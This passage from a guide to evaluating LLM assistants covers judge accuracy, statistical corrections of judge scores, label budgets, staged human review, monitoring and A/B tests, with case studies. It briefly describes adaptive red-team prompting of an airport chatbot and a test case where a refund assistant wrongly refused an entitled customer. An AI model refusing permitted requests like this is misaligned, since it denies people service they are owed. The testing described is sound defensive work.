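A judge that does well on ordinary conversations may do much worse on red-team transcripts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on outputs from attacks on several models, drawn from a full set of 6,642. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges did not solve the problem.

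These were older judges, and the researchers had people label only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to grade. The result is a fair warning about difficult cases, but judges probably fail less often on a complete set of red-team transcripts.

*SARSteer* (2025) reports a much better result from 500 responses labelled by people who could not see the judge's verdicts. The judge missed only three of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.81. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then discussed the danger or suggested something safer, so the judge had apparently reacted to the topic.

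Language-model judges have much of their trouble with borderline responses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one person's on 72 of 105 responses, with a kappa of 0.56. They matched 67 of the 74 that the person had labelled as complying, refusing or asking for clarification, but only five of the other 31. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly found that judges were more consistent on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all. A clearer rubric could settle that disagreement.

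Judge errors can also inflate the apparent success of automated attacks. If software tries hundreds of variations and stops at the first one the judge flags, it may have found a mistake by the judge instead of a weakness in the product. Code already checks the refund shop's identity rule. For findings that depend on meaning, such as whether the assistant encouraged a customer to lie, people should confirm each flagged transcript and read a sample of the ones the judge passed. The shop should also measure the judge's agreement with people separately on red-team transcripts, because the 200 conversations above don't measure how well the judge handles attacks.

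## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

A judge that misgrades single conversations also produces a misleading pass rate. Suppose the refund shop runs its assistant on 5,000 randomly chosen past refund requests, with a language model playing each customer. Nobody has recorded the right decision for these requests, so the judge gets the refund policy and grades the whole conversation, including the decision. It passes 4,600 conversations, or 92%. Because the sample is large, the usual 95% interval is only 91.2% to 92.8%, and the assistant seems to have met its 90% criterion.

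Grading decisions is harder than grading messages, so the shop cannot reuse the error rates it measured for messages. Refund staff grade a new calibration set of 100 good conversations and 100 bad ones. On this set, the judge's sensitivity, the share of good conversations it passes, is 0.98. Its specificity, the share of bad conversations it fails, is 0.60.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Call the true pass rate θ, the sensitivity q₁ and the specificity q₀. The judge passes two kinds of conversation: good ones that it recognises, which make up θ·q₁ of the total, and bad ones that it misses, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Its expected pass rate p is the sum:

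p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. For the refund assistant it gives 0.52/0.58, or 89.7%, so about 4,483 of the 5,000 conversations were good and 517 were bad. The judge failed about 90 good ones and passed about 207 bad ones, which made its score 2.3 points too high.

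The two kinds of error cancel out when the true pass rate is (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 95.2% for this judge. Below that rate, the judge passes more bad conversations than it fails good ones, so the raw score is too high. Above it, the reverse is true and the raw score is too low. An assistant with a true pass rate of 70% would score 80.6%, and one with a true rate of 98% would score 96.8%. The raw score also understates improvements, rising by only 5.8 points when the true rate rises by ten.

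The bias can be much larger than in this example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade another model's reasoning on multiple-choice law questions. The judge passed 72.3% of the answers, but only 33.4% were right.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people 94% of the time can still give a score up to six percentage points too high or too low, because all its errors may be in the same direction. The refund judge would agree with staff on about 94% of ordinary conversations.

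### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds some uncertainty. With n judged conversations, m₁ good calibration cases and m₀ bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the refund assistant, the square root of this is 2.4 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 85% to 94%. The shop cannot tell whether the assistant has met the 90% criterion. It has to settle that when it weighs all its results to decide on the release.

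About 80% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the sensitivity estimate, even though the judge made only two mistakes on the 100 good cases. Nearly nine in ten conversations are good, so a small error in the sensitivity affects most of the sample. If the judge had wrongly failed four good cases instead of two, the corrected rate would have been 92.9%. Grading another 5,000 conversations with the same judge would barely reduce the variance, because the 5,000 it has already graded account for only 7% of it.

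The simple interval is unreliable when it is based on two mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to each calibration count and adjust the judge's pass rate similarly, which widens the interval to about 85% to 97%. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

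### When a judge saves labels

The shop could have skipped the judge and had its staff grade 200 random conversations. If they had passed 89.7% of them, the interval would again have been about 85% to 94%, though slightly narrower, at 4.2 points either way instead of 4.8. Having the judge score 5,000 conversations therefore saved no human work.

A judge corrected in this way beats human grading alone only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate the required accuracy when both methods use the same number of randomly chosen labels and the judge can grade unlimited conversations. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are good. When 90% are good, both must be about 93%, because human grading is already fairly precise at high pass rates.

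None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so a team has to check its judge on its own task.

Staff at the refund shop would also have to grade roughly 970 random conversations to find 100 bad ones, because only about one in ten is bad. Those 970 labels would be enough to estimate the pass rate to within two percentage points either way, without a judge.

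Two quicker ways to collect bad conversations can overstate the judge's specificity. If staff look for them among the conversations the judge failed, where more than three quarters really are bad, specificity will come out as 100%, because the judge has caught every failure in that group. Failures from red-teaming or old complaints may be easier to spot than ordinary ones. If the judge catches 60% of them but only half of ordinary failures, the shop will estimate a pass rate of 89.7% when the true rate is 87.5%.

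### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses human labels only to measure the judge. If staff have graded a random sample, their labels also show directly how many conversations are good. Prediction-powered inference starts from that figure and uses the judge to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe a version that also sets how much weight to give the judge. For a pass rate, the estimate is:

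θ = h + λ(p − c)

Here h is the staff's pass rate on the labelled conversations, c is the judge's pass rate on the same conversations, and p is the judge's pass rate on the rest. When the weight λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and when it is 1, the formula becomes the original version of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose staff grade 200 of the 5,000 conversations, chosen at random, and pass 89% of them. The judge passes 91% of those 200 and 92% of the other 4,800. The labelled sample therefore seems slightly worse than the rest, and the formula raises the staff's figure to make up for it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight for pass/fail labels:

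λ = n/(n + m) × θ(q₁ − p) / [p(1 − p)]

With m = 200 labelled and n = 4,800 unlabelled conversations, λ is about 0.70. The estimate is 0.89 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 89.7%, with an interval of about 86% to 93%.

| Method | Human labels | 95% interval | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | None | 91% to 93% | The judge makes no errors, or they cancel out |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 good and 100 bad cases | 85% to 94% (85% to 97% adjusted) | The judge's error rates are the same in both sets |
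| Staff only | 200 random | 85% to 94% | The labelled sample is random |
| PPI++ | 200 random | 86% to 93% | The labelled sample is random |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 340 labels would without a judge. Grading more conversations with the same judge could not raise that number much above 350, a limit that depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This matters for companies that build on the newest model, since they may have no stronger one to judge it.

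Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. They tested both on Chatbot Arena votes with 10% of the data labelled, which was fewer than 50 votes per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen.

The comparison changes if the labelled cases have a different mix of good and bad. The shop's first calibration set was half good and half bad by design. Staff passed 50% of it and the judge passed 69%, so PPI++ with the same weight would give 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.23, or 66%. This is badly wrong because the formula treats the 50% as an estimate of the assistant's pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is unaffected because it uses the judge's pass rates on good and bad cases separately.

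Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. When they held the true pass rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's pass rate from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of bad cases changes, but not when bad cases become harder or easier to recognise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of request can alter a judge's error rates. They suggest measuring the rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. The shop should use PPI++ when it can label a random sample of the conversations it wants to assess, and Rogan–Gladen when it has to rely on labels collected some other way.

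### Reusing labels to compare two versions

If the judge's error rates never changed, the shop could measure them once and correct the scores of every later version without new human labels. Fiedler tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read the models' reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels, and a third of the questions formed the calibration set.

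Fiedler uses Youden's J to summarise the quality of a judge:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The refund judge's J is 0.58. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so a low J magnifies every error in the numerator.

In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Fiedler's estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones, were:

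| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

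With shared labels, the correction picked the wrong model with high confidence. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction applied Qwen's pass rate to both models, so it counted many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

The raw difference between the two models, −12.7, already had the wrong sign. When two models share calibration labels, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. The correction can therefore never fix a wrong sign and only makes the error larger.

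No method did well with judges this poor. PPI++ with separate labels correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

The refund shop could make the same mistake with a much better judge. Suppose a new version of the assistant has a true pass rate of 92%, but its writing style leads the judge to wrongly fail more good conversations, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 98% to 94%. The judge passes 89.7% of the new version's conversations. Correcting that score with the old labels gives 85.7%, and the shop would reject a version that is better than the one it has.

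Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing labels. The check requires labelling some outputs from each model, which reduces the amount of labelling saved. A clear difference rules out sharing, but shared labels can still mislead when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead of the other model. With shared labels, Gemma appeared to be 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

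Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected, which method corrected it, how many labels the correction used and whether they came from the same model. Reports should also give sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, plus the difference in J for any comparison, and explain which sources of uncertainty the main interval covers. If J is low or differs between models, the team should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most flattering result. For the refund assistant, the report would give a J of 0.58 with an interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.68.

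### Spending a fixed budget of labels

A team with a fixed budget has to divide it between human labels and judge verdicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the rule that the share of the money spent on labels should equal the share of the variance that comes from calibration. Suppose a label costs the shop $5 and a verdict costs two cents. Its 200 labels then account for 91% of the spending. The calibration set accounts for 93% of the variance, so the split is about right. The study's own experiment labelled 5% of the cases, when about 17% would have been best. The best share rises if several versions can use the same labels, but Fiedler's results show how risky that reuse is.

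For the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the shop must also choose how many good and bad cases to label. Lee and colleagues' formula gives about 144 good and 56 bad cases instead of 100 of each, because uncertainty about the sensitivity contributes most to the error. This split narrows the simple interval from ±4.8 points to ±4.4, which is still slightly wider than the interval from 200 random labels and no judge. Staff also cannot select this split in advance, because they don't know which conversations are good until they have graded them.

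Evaluators can see the judge's scores before choosing which outputs people will label. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared ways of using such scores to make that choice in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). They tested them on three sets of human preferences between answers, and on the outputs of 19 question-answering systems. As a starting point, they recommend grouping outputs by judge score, having people label the same proportion of each group at random, and averaging the labels with each group weighted by its size. Without the grouping, the squared error on the preference data was 7% to 62% higher. Once outputs were in ten groups per category, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

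A pass/fail judge splits the shop's conversations into two groups. The shop would label 184 of the 4,600 conversations the judge passed and 16 of the 400 it failed. The interval is about 86% to 93%, as with PPI++, and the only calculation needed is an average.

More elaborate schemes are riskier. Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to the groups where the judge's scores implied more uncertainty. The effect on the 19 systems ranged from halving the squared error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the judge's scores implied almost no uncertainty about its top group, so the scheme cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but only 77% of the group's answers were good.

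For all 19 systems, spending at least a fifth of the labels on a pilot to find the uncertain groups did worse than relying on the judge's scores. A blend of the two methods did better for 17 of the systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The shop should start with equal proportions and change them only if past labels show where the judge is unreliable.

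### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. They note that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments. The choice of target can determine whether the assistant meets its criterion.

Suppose three staff members each grade the same 100 conversations. All three pass 80 of them, two of the three pass another 15, and nobody passes the remaining five. The pass rate is 95% by majority vote, 90% if the shop averages the votes, and 80% if it requires all three to agree. Before anyone starts grading, the shop should decide whose judgment counts and which of these rules to use.

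The rule also affects which correction the shop can use. Sensitivity and specificity require every conversation to be either good or bad, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate works with a majority vote but not with a fractional score such as two thirds. PPI++ can use fractions, and so can the weighted average from Liu and colleagues, whose data included human scores averaged over several votes.

Finally, the rule determines how to allocate the labels. If the shop wants the average vote, 600 conversations with one randomly assigned grader each give a more precise estimate than 200 conversations with three graders each. A majority vote needs several graders per conversation, so the same number of labels covers fewer conversations. Even with the average vote, the shop should have two people grade some of the conversations, because single grades cannot show how often its experts disagree.

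## The order in which companies apply the methods, from development to live use

Expert labels cost too much to collect after every change to a product. The refund shop pays $6 for the LLM judge to grade 300 conversations, at two cents each, and $1,000 for staff to label 200, at $5 each. It can afford to run the judge several times a day, but it has to save its staff's time for the points where their grades matter most.

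Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change and every model upgrade, before the new version reaches users. Monitoring starts after launch, and A/B tests check significant changes once the product has enough users. Staff read user feedback constantly and a sample of transcripts every week. Anthropic reserves formal human grading for checking LLM judges and for outputs whose quality is a matter of opinion. For the refund assistant, the sequence might look like this:

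| Stage | What runs, and how often | Who owns it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Regression suite after every change; capability suite and judge daily | Developers, with cases from refund staff | A version that still does everything the last one did |
| Check before release | Hidden test cases and a large judged sample with human labels for each release; red-teaming for each new model, tool or policy | Product manager, with security specialists and refund staff | Confirmed failures for the developers, and results for the release decision |
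| Limited release | Staff review of refunds, and an A/B test on a share of customers, for several weeks | Product manager and refund staff | Failure rates among real customers |
| Live use | Code checks on every refund, a judge on a daily sample, expert reading every week | A developer on call for alerts; refund staff for the weekly sample | New test cases, and corrections to the judge |

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this work among its staff. The most effective was to have a dedicated team maintain the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the test cases and ran the tests. Anthropic suggests that salespeople and customer-success managers can add cases too, with help from its coding assistant. Refund staff could also describe a case in plain English and leave the code to a developer.

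### One failure from discovery to live use

In the red-team exercise, the assistant refused a refund to a customer who was entitled to one and had mentioned a family emergency. A second person confirmed the finding by repeating the test 20 times and getting ten refusals. Suppose the customer wanted $30 back for a broken lamp. The developers trace the refusal to an instruction to distrust emotional appeals, and they rewrite that instruction.

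They then add a matched pair of cases to the regression suite. Both customers tell the same story about the lamp, but only one passes the identity check. The repaired assistant handles each case correctly 20 times in a row, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the repair worked.

In its first month of live use, the assistant has 10,000 conversations and refuses 3,000 claims. The shop uses an LLM judge to find refusals where the customer mentioned an emergency, and it flags 130. Refund staff read all 130 and decide that 12 were wrong under the policy. As in the earlier example, 240 of the 10,000 customers are entitled to a refund and mention an emergency. The unrepaired assistant would have refused about 120 of them, so the repair seems to have removed nine in ten of these failures.

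The judge may have missed some wrongful refusals of this kind, so staff also read 200 of the other 2,870 refusals, chosen at random. They find no more, but there could still be about 40 among the refusals nobody has read, more than three times the number already found.

Staff pay the 12 customers. Eight of them had mentioned the emergency before giving an order number, unlike the customer with the lamp. The developers therefore write a second pair of cases in which the customer mentions the emergency first, using invented names and addresses.

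### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax, the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. Two firms tested a copy of it in the Singapore pilot. The pilot's case studies do not include test results, so they show what each method tested but not how many failures it found.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), Guardrails AI generated about 100 simulated conversations for each topic in the airport's knowledge base. Three automated graders then checked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. The grader for invented facts split each answer into claims and compared each one with the knowledge base. Guardrails AI revised the graders over three or four rounds to match criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its staff checked a sample of verdicts from every topic.

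In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport vice-president says the simulations helped identify cases the airport had overlooked or tested too little. This is a customer's endorsement on a vendor's website, but the case study also reports that testing priorities changed midway because the simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns. That is some evidence that the airport learned something new from the simulations.

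The other firm, PRISM Eval, sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including discrimination and illegal activities. Its software adapted the attacks as it went. A judge scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information, and any score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get an unwanted answer. There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so the airport had to judge the figure against its own expectations. The tool was designed mainly for testing models on their own, and the case study recommends adding attacks aimed at the filters and other parts of a full chatbot.

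A chatbot that refused every question would never invent a fact or give harmful instructions, so it would do well on both firms' other tests. The false-refusal measure guards against this. It is the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit and covered by its knowledge base.

The share of flagged refusals that were wrong depends on how many requests the chatbot was right to refuse. In the refund example, 12 of the 130 flagged refusals were wrong, or 9%, but the chatbot wrongly refused 5% of the 240 entitled customers who mentioned an emergency. If more people with invalid claims mentioned emergencies and the chatbot correctly refused them, the 9% would fall, even though the chatbot would still wrongly refuse entitled customers just as often. A team should therefore report both figures.

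The attack tests took about 50 hours of PRISM Eval's time and 50 hours of the airport's, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer to connect the two systems. Guardrails AI's work had three phases: a baseline test, improvements and a second test to see whether the improvements had worked.

### Changi General Hospital's report summariser

The hospital wanted to use its colonoscopy report summariser without having a person check every summary. The AI Verify Foundation reports that SoftServe tested the summariser on about 100 anonymised reports for which experts had recorded eight key facts and the right recommendation. The hospital changed the summariser's instructions so that it also listed the facts in a fixed format, which let code compare them with those the experts had recorded.

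Testing the facts separately exposed errors that a test of the final output would have missed. Sometimes the summariser got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because several findings can each lead to the same advice. The refund assistant could also reach the right decision from a wrong fact. If it misreads the delivery date of an item that the shop never takes back, it will still correctly refuse the refund and pass the end-state check. The same mistake with a returnable item may lead to the wrong decision.

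SoftServe also used code to check for contradictions. For example, if a report lists no adenomas (a type of polyp), the field for the size of the largest adenoma should be empty. These checks need no expert labels, so a hospital could run them on every live report as well as on the test set. The testers noticed that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, which gave the developers a specific improvement to try.

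The whole exercise took about 30 hours. The testers thought 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones. By the rule of three, the true error rate could have been as high as 3% even if every recommendation had been right. It remained difficult to get more expert labels to test each improvement.

### Dropbox Dash

Dash is Dropbox's workplace assistant for finding documents and answering questions about them. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox moved from improvised checks of Dash to a fixed testing routine.

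The team started with public question-answering datasets, then added queries from Dropbox employees using Dash and questions that a language model had written about the kinds of files people share. At first it scored the answers with standard text-comparison measures such as ROUGE, which counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. These measures caught wildly wrong answers, but an answer could score well without citing its source. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, gave high scores to answers that contained invented file names.

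LLM judges replaced these scores for most purposes. They check whether an answer is clear and addresses the question, and whether the documents support it. The team labels a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks to see whether the judges have drifted, and engineers review 5–10% of the regression suite for each release.

Dropbox blocks a change if a citation is missing. It also blocks a change that fails a numerical limit, such as a minimum of 0.85 for a score of how well Dash finds the right sources, or a requirement that 95% of answers arrive within five seconds. Low scores for tone and formatting do not hold up a release, but staff track them over time on a dashboard.

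Each proposed code change triggers about 150 test queries, with results in under ten minutes. Staging, a copy of the live system, then uses larger and more varied test sets with stricter thresholds. The larger sets are needed because 150 queries can easily miss a decline of two or three points.

After release, the same judges score a continuous sample of live answers. A sharp drop in scores sends an alert and can trigger a return to the previous version. Low-scoring live answers become new test cases. Many of the regressions came from small edits to Dash's instructions, and changing a single word could badly reduce the accuracy of citations, so it is worth running the regression suite even when a change looks trivial.

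When an answer fails, engineers look for the cause by checking, in order, whether Dash found the right document, whether it used the document, and whether the judge graded the answer correctly. This procedure resembles the hospital's tests of intermediate steps, but Dropbox applies it after a failure.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not report how many failures reached users before and after these changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also do not mention red-teaming, though Dropbox may do it separately. The routine they describe is best at catching the kinds of failures that staff or users have already encountered.

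### Human review that tapers

A company can limit the damage from unknown failures by having people check the product's first live decisions, then checking fewer as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

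Only the first stage can prevent harm rather than just detect it. By the rule of three, if physicians found no errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and 500 patients would lower that limit to 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake, which is doubtful if they start approving prescriptions by habit, as people did with approval requests in Microsoft's red-team exercises.

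The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla's safety protocol binding for the 12-month pilot, and all parties must sign any change to it. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The agreement is explicitly not a state endorsement of the technology.

The refund shop could copy this pattern, with staff approving the first 100 refunds and reviewing the next 400 within a day. It should also decide beforehand how many errors would stop it from reducing review further, since reaching 500 refunds doesn't justify less review if 20 of them were wrong. If the shop switches to a new model, it should restart the count, because the earlier results came from the old one.

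Once the shop checks only a sample, it will find problems more slowly. If 1% of refunds are wrong and staff read 50 a week, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund that week. That is fast enough for a $40 mistake, but code must check every refund against the hard limit.

Reviewers can also concentrate on low-confidence cases, as some of the agent developers described earlier do. The AI Verify Foundation similarly suggests that the hospital's software pass a report to a person whenever it has low confidence in an extracted fact. Reviewers still need to sample the high-confidence cases, because those can also be wrong and no one would otherwise see the errors.

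### Monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests

Monitoring means tracking a live product's behaviour and errors. It covers requests that no tester imagined, but there are usually no known right answers to check responses against, and some users have already encountered a problem by the time monitoring detects it.

An alert based on too few conversations can go off by chance. Suppose the judge normally passes 92% of the refund assistant's conversations, and the shop sets an alert for anything below 90%. If the judge grades 100 conversations a day, the alert will go off on nearly one day in five even when nothing has changed. If the shop applies the same threshold to a week's 700 conversations, it will get a false alarm in only about 2% of weeks. A weekly alert takes longer to reveal a sudden fault, so the shop could also run a daily alert with a lower threshold.

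User feedback, such as ratings and complaints, can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Anthropic warns that this feedback is sparse, comes from users who choose to give it, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Feedback on a refund assistant is also biased by customers' financial interest, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, and one who is rightly refused may leave a bad rating. The shop should read complaints for examples of failures, but it should not treat the share of happy customers as a measure of accuracy.

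An A/B test is the best way to find out whether a change causes a better result, because it assigns versions at random. The shop should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, so that returning customers get the same version.

A/B tests can be slow. Suppose 80% of conversations end without a handover to staff or another contact within seven days, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 82%. It needs about 6,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. At 10,000 conversations a month, that takes over five weeks, plus a week to see which customers contact the shop again. An A/B test also can't check the hard limit, because two fraudulent refunds in 10,000 conversations are too few to compare.

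### Whether pre-release scores predict live results

If pre-release scores reliably predicted live results, the shop could skip many A/B tests. However, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) points out that researchers validate nearly every method of grading dialogue against human judgments and seldom ask whether conversations that people rate highly lead to better outcomes.

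Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains that even if a judge grades individual answers exactly as experts do, a change that raises its score may do nothing for customers. To release a change on the judge's score alone, a company needs evidence from many earlier changes of the same kind, including how each one affected both the score and the live result.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the example of a customer-support assistant. Before release, a judge scores its replies on whether they resolve customers' problems correctly under the company's policy. The live result is the share of problems resolved with no handover to a person and no further contact within seven days. True changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects. But measurement error accounts for a fifth of the variation in the recorded score changes and half of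 the variation in the recorded live effects. In the company's records, score changes would therefore explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variation in live effects. Subtracting the known measurement error recovers the 60%.

Even a relationship that strong would not replace many A/B tests. Suppose the company accepts a 5% risk that a change it releases does not help customers. With the example's figures, Schultzberg's formula lets it skip the A/B test only if the score rises by at least 3.8 percentage points. About 7% of changes would meet that threshold, another 2–3% would score badly enough to abandon, and the remaining roughly 90% would still need a test.

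Real relationships may be weaker. In 183 experiments from a public archive of headline tests by the media site Upworthy, Schultzberg found only a weak link between the two results, and the rule sent every change to an A/B test. Headlines are very different from support conversations, so these experiments do not show how well the rule would work for an assistant.

The strongest evidence on a live assistant comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then used it to score replies from different versions of the assistant in a fixed set of 4,832 conversations. They used earlier A/B tests to convert differences in score into expected differences in engagement over seven days. They then kept the formula unchanged and compared its predictions with the results of eight later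 experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and the existing one.

The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were right with the share of real effects the method found. The converted score, which they had calibrated against live results, reached an F1 of 81.1% and never predicted a rise where there was a clear fall, or the reverse. The unconverted score from the same model reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

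The 113 comparisons are weaker evidence than 113 separate tests would be, because they overlap and come from only eight experiments. The researchers computed the predictions before the results were in but chose their analysis afterwards. Agreement was best when the two versions used models of clearly different ability, but product teams often compare small edits. Li, Nath and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which versions to test first, and still rely on A/B tests to decide what to release.

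*A/B Agent* (2026), another industrial study, found a correlation of 0.67 between an LLM judge's overall scores and live A/B results, and 0.74 for its scores on correctness. The judge graded proposed business strategies, so the figures may not apply to an assistant's replies.

A high success rate can also be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) looks at judges that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. The new page wins most of the tests in published collections, so a judge that always picks it is right about 75–85% of the time but doesn't help anyone choose between pages. The refund shop should compare any prediction method with always choosing the new version.

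With only a handful of past A/B tests, the shop cannot establish a reliable relationship between its pre-release scores and live results. It can start recording both for every change and, in the meantime, use the scores to choose which versions to test. If it later releases some changes on their scores alone, Schultzberg recommends still sending a random share of them to an A/B test. Otherwise, the shop would have no live results for those changes and could not tell whether the relationship still held.

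### When satisfaction and activity differ from the outcome

Predicting engagement accurately is useful only if engagement reflects the product's purpose. A customer who returns to a refund assistant within six hours has probably not received the refund, yet Meta's measure would count that return as a success. Randomised trials of AI tutors are a good way to study this problem because the intended outcome is learning, which researchers can measure separately from students' activity and opinions.

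Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone in which activity and learning rose together. Half of the mathematics classes used Google's Gemini tutor in lessons that their teachers had designed. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. They used the tutor for 15 hours on average, a quarter more than Google had asked for, and teachers described students rushing to the lessons. But the students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, which Google could not have learned from the hours of use or the students' enthusiasm.

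At a US university, a different tutor had the opposite effect. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. A dashboard that counted requests would have recorded this as healthy use, although about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions and only 11% were for practice or test preparation.

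The fall in course participation was a better warning, but it was ambiguous at the time. Students who can ask a tutor about deadlines have less reason to open the course page, so some decline would be normal even if the tutor worked well. If instructors gave marks for participation, the decline could also have lowered grades directly.

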